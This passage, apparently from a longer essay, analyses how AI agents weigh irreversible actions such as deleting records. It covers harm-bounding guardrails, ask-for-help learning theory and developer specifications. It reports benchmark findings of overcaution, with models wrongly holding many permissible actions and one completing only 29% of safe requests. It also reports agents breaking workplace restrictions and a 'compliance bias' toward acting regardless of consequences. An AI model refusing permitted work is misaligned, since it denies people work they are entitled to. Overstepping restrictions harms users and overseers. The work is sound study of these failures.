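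This type of guardrail blocks reversible and irreversible harm alike. An approver who cares about permanence could define harm as a loss that nobody can repair within 90 days, and the theorem would then bound the probability of such a loss. But she would still depend on the records of past harm. Bengio and colleagues note that as long as the recording works, no data can distinguish the theory that harm has occurred from the theory that someone has recorded harm.

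Later work deals with irreversible mistakes more directly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and try to maximise the product of these chances. They prove that in general an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is learnable in a standard technical sense, the agent can ask less and less often while its shortfall against the mentor shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to environments in which actions have lasting effects. Their agent applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Its shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly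 than the number of steps, so each becomes negligible per step.

These results justify a form of caution other than a premium on irreversibility. When the engineer doesn't understand a permanent plan, she can ask someone who does, and ask less often as she learns, without having to require an ever larger predicted benefit.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the guardrail into a larger design. A predictor with no goals of its own estimates the harm an output would cause, and the system withholds the output if its predicted log-odds of harm exceed those for abstaining by more than a threshold. Comparing with abstaining is better than setting an absolute limit, because refusing also carries risks. But the safety argument covers only predictors that would mislead people in a coordinated way. It excludes honest mistakes caused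 by too little data, which are most of what the engineer worries about.

### The cost of too much caution

If *e* really is 1%, archiving a batch instead of deleting it loses 1.22 on average, even after counting the errors the company can then undo. Refusing both plans loses 8.9. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often AI models incur such losses.

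Serdar and Mertayak's benchmark has 106 written scenarios, each stopped just before an agent would send, pay, delete or change something. A model reads the request, the proposed action and the available evidence, and decides whether to proceed or hold. Asking a question or requesting approval counts as holding. The correct answer is to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold in 50. They tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, ran each scenario five times and took the majority verdict.

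| Correct answer | Opportunities for error | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,677 | 471 | 28.1% |
| Hold | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% |

Many scenarios come from public incidents, and some have a "mirror" that looks similar but has the opposite evidence. In one incident, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations held back. In its mirror, an agent is about to send one notice after signed checks of the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure, and only six combinations proceeded. Overall, the models were right on 98.5% of the incidents and 63.8% of the mirrors.

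More reasoning sometimes made a model too cautious. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly held 14.3% of the permissible actions with minimal reasoning and 30.4% with high reasoning. But high reasoning reduced GPT-5.4 nano's rate from 80.4% to 44.6%.

The direction of the errors is the same in several checks. Excluding 17 scenarios where the test software automatically added a risk warning, the rates are 19.4% and 1.25%. With labels from a majority of three independent raters, they are 41.1% and 0.36%. But those labels also shrink the gap between incidents and mirrors from about 35 points to about 4, which greatly weakens the evidence that models react to a scenario's resemblance to a famous disaster. Serdar and Mertayak did not match the two groups of scenarios for difficulty. They used a single prompt, in which they told models to ask about actions that were "sensitive", "protected" or hard to reverse,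 and this may have encouraged some of the wrong holds. They fixed the list of models in June 2026, so it omits the newest.

Whether a 28% rate of wrong holds is too high depends on what happens to the plans a model holds. Suppose 1,000 deletion requests reach the engineer, the forecast is wrong in 25 of them, and a model screens them with the benchmark's error rates. With the payoffs of the storage example and *d* at 0.8, the totals are:

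| Policy | Total value |
|---|---|
| Approve every deletion | 7,250 |
| Archive every batch | 7,200 |
| Screen, and refuse what the model holds | 6,985 |
| Screen, and archive what the model holds | 8,583 |

Screening does worse than approving everything if a hold means refusal, because the model refuses about 274 good deletions to stop about 25 bad ones. If a hold means archiving, each mistaken hold adds a loss of only 2, and screening is clearly the best policy. The real error rates on deletion requests could be quite different, but a reversible alternative with a small loss makes overcaution much less harmful.

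The 1.0% figure may also be too reassuring, because the scenarios give the model all the relevant evidence. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents 110 ordinary workplace requests in simulated offices and leaves them to find the restrictions in the records. The safest of four model configurations, GPT-6 Astra, broke a restriction at least once in five attempts on 27.3% of tasks, so at least 5.5% of all its attempts included a violation. Agents that are too hesitant when shown that an action is safe can still act too readily when they have to discover for themselves that an action is unsafe.

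Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the usual incentives favour acting, and they call the result *compliance bias*. Human raters prefer confident answers that complete the task, so training rewards such answers. Many benchmarks give no credit for a justified pause, and some give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Companies then track completion rates, which fall when agents ask questions.

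In their own tests, models failed to stop some hazardous requests and failed to complete some safe ones. The tests ran seven models on 120 simulated hazardous requests, which lacked some necessary information or authority, and 24 safe ones, which lacked neither. With no special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped 51% of the hazardous requests and completed 92% of the safe ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped 62% of the hazardous requests but completed only 29% of the safe ones.

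Telling the models to be careful had uneven effects. With that instruction, GPT-4o stopped 83% of hazardous requests, up from 53%, but completed only 4% of safe ones, down from 79%. A check outside the model, which looked for specific missing inputs, unconfirmed facts or missing approvals, stopped 88% to 91% of hazardous requests across the seven models and let through 75% to 92% of safe ones. There were only 24 safe requests, so the 75% to 92% range is rough, but the difference for GPT-4o is far too large to be noise.

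The two lines of work are compatible, because models may learn both to finish tasks almost regardless of the consequences and to back away from anything that resembles a scandal. A general instruction to give irreversibility more weight would reduce the first error but increase the second. The engineer would do better to require particular facts, such as a list of the programs that use the records, before the model takes a permanent step.

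### Counting the same loss twice

An approver may apply several arguments for caution to the same loss and so count it more than once. The premium already includes the value of being able to restore the records, 95*de*. When *e* is 2% and *d* is 0.8, that value is 1.52, and deletion still leads by 0.44 after the engineer has allowed for it. If the planner's report lists "option value of the archive: 1.52" as a separate benefit and she adds it again, the archive appears to lead by 1.08, and she wrongly chooses it. She can add, once, the value of news that the example leaves out, such as a forthcoming audit rule that would change what the company wants to keep.

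Risk aversion can also be counted twice. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost the company 60 in money, but she writes −100 because a loss of that size would threaten its survival. The −100 already includes her risk aversion. If she then applies the multiplier rule because the company couldn't bear the loss, she counts it again. She can also use the rule only if she has a separate reason, such as distrust of the model.

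Safety margins can build up in estimates of *e* in the same way. An agent whose track record suggests 1% might report 2% to be safe, and the engineer might double that because agents are optimistic. At 4% she archives the records, although 1% would favour deletion. She should ask for the unadjusted figure and the evidence for it. She should also check whether anyone has already reduced the promised benefit to correct for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking plan to disappoint.

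### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these affect how cautious a planner will be before the approver sees its plan. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since revised, separates mistakes about what the user wants from mistakes in carrying it out (OpenAI, 2025). For the first, a model should consider which of its actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. For the second, the advice includes controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

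Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to harmful values, a lack of wisdom or limited knowledge, including limited knowledge of a model's context. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy lacks knowledge of its context. The document contrasts guiding a model through clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement.

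None of these passages specifies how likely an error must be before an agent should ask, or how much greater the expected benefit of a permanent action must be than that of a reversible one. A single number would suit few cases, since the right extra weight depends on the loss and the chance of a timely reversal, which vary by action. But without any figures, two models could both follow the advice and treat the same deletion differently.

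Serdar and Mertayak weight errors by irreversibility in a secondary score for their benchmark. An error counts 1 if the action is easy to reverse, 2 if moderately hard and 4 if very hard. People assigned the scenarios to these levels by judgement. In the storage example, the loss from a wrong forecast is 100 if nobody can restore the records and 5 if somebody restores them in time, a ratio of 20 to 1.
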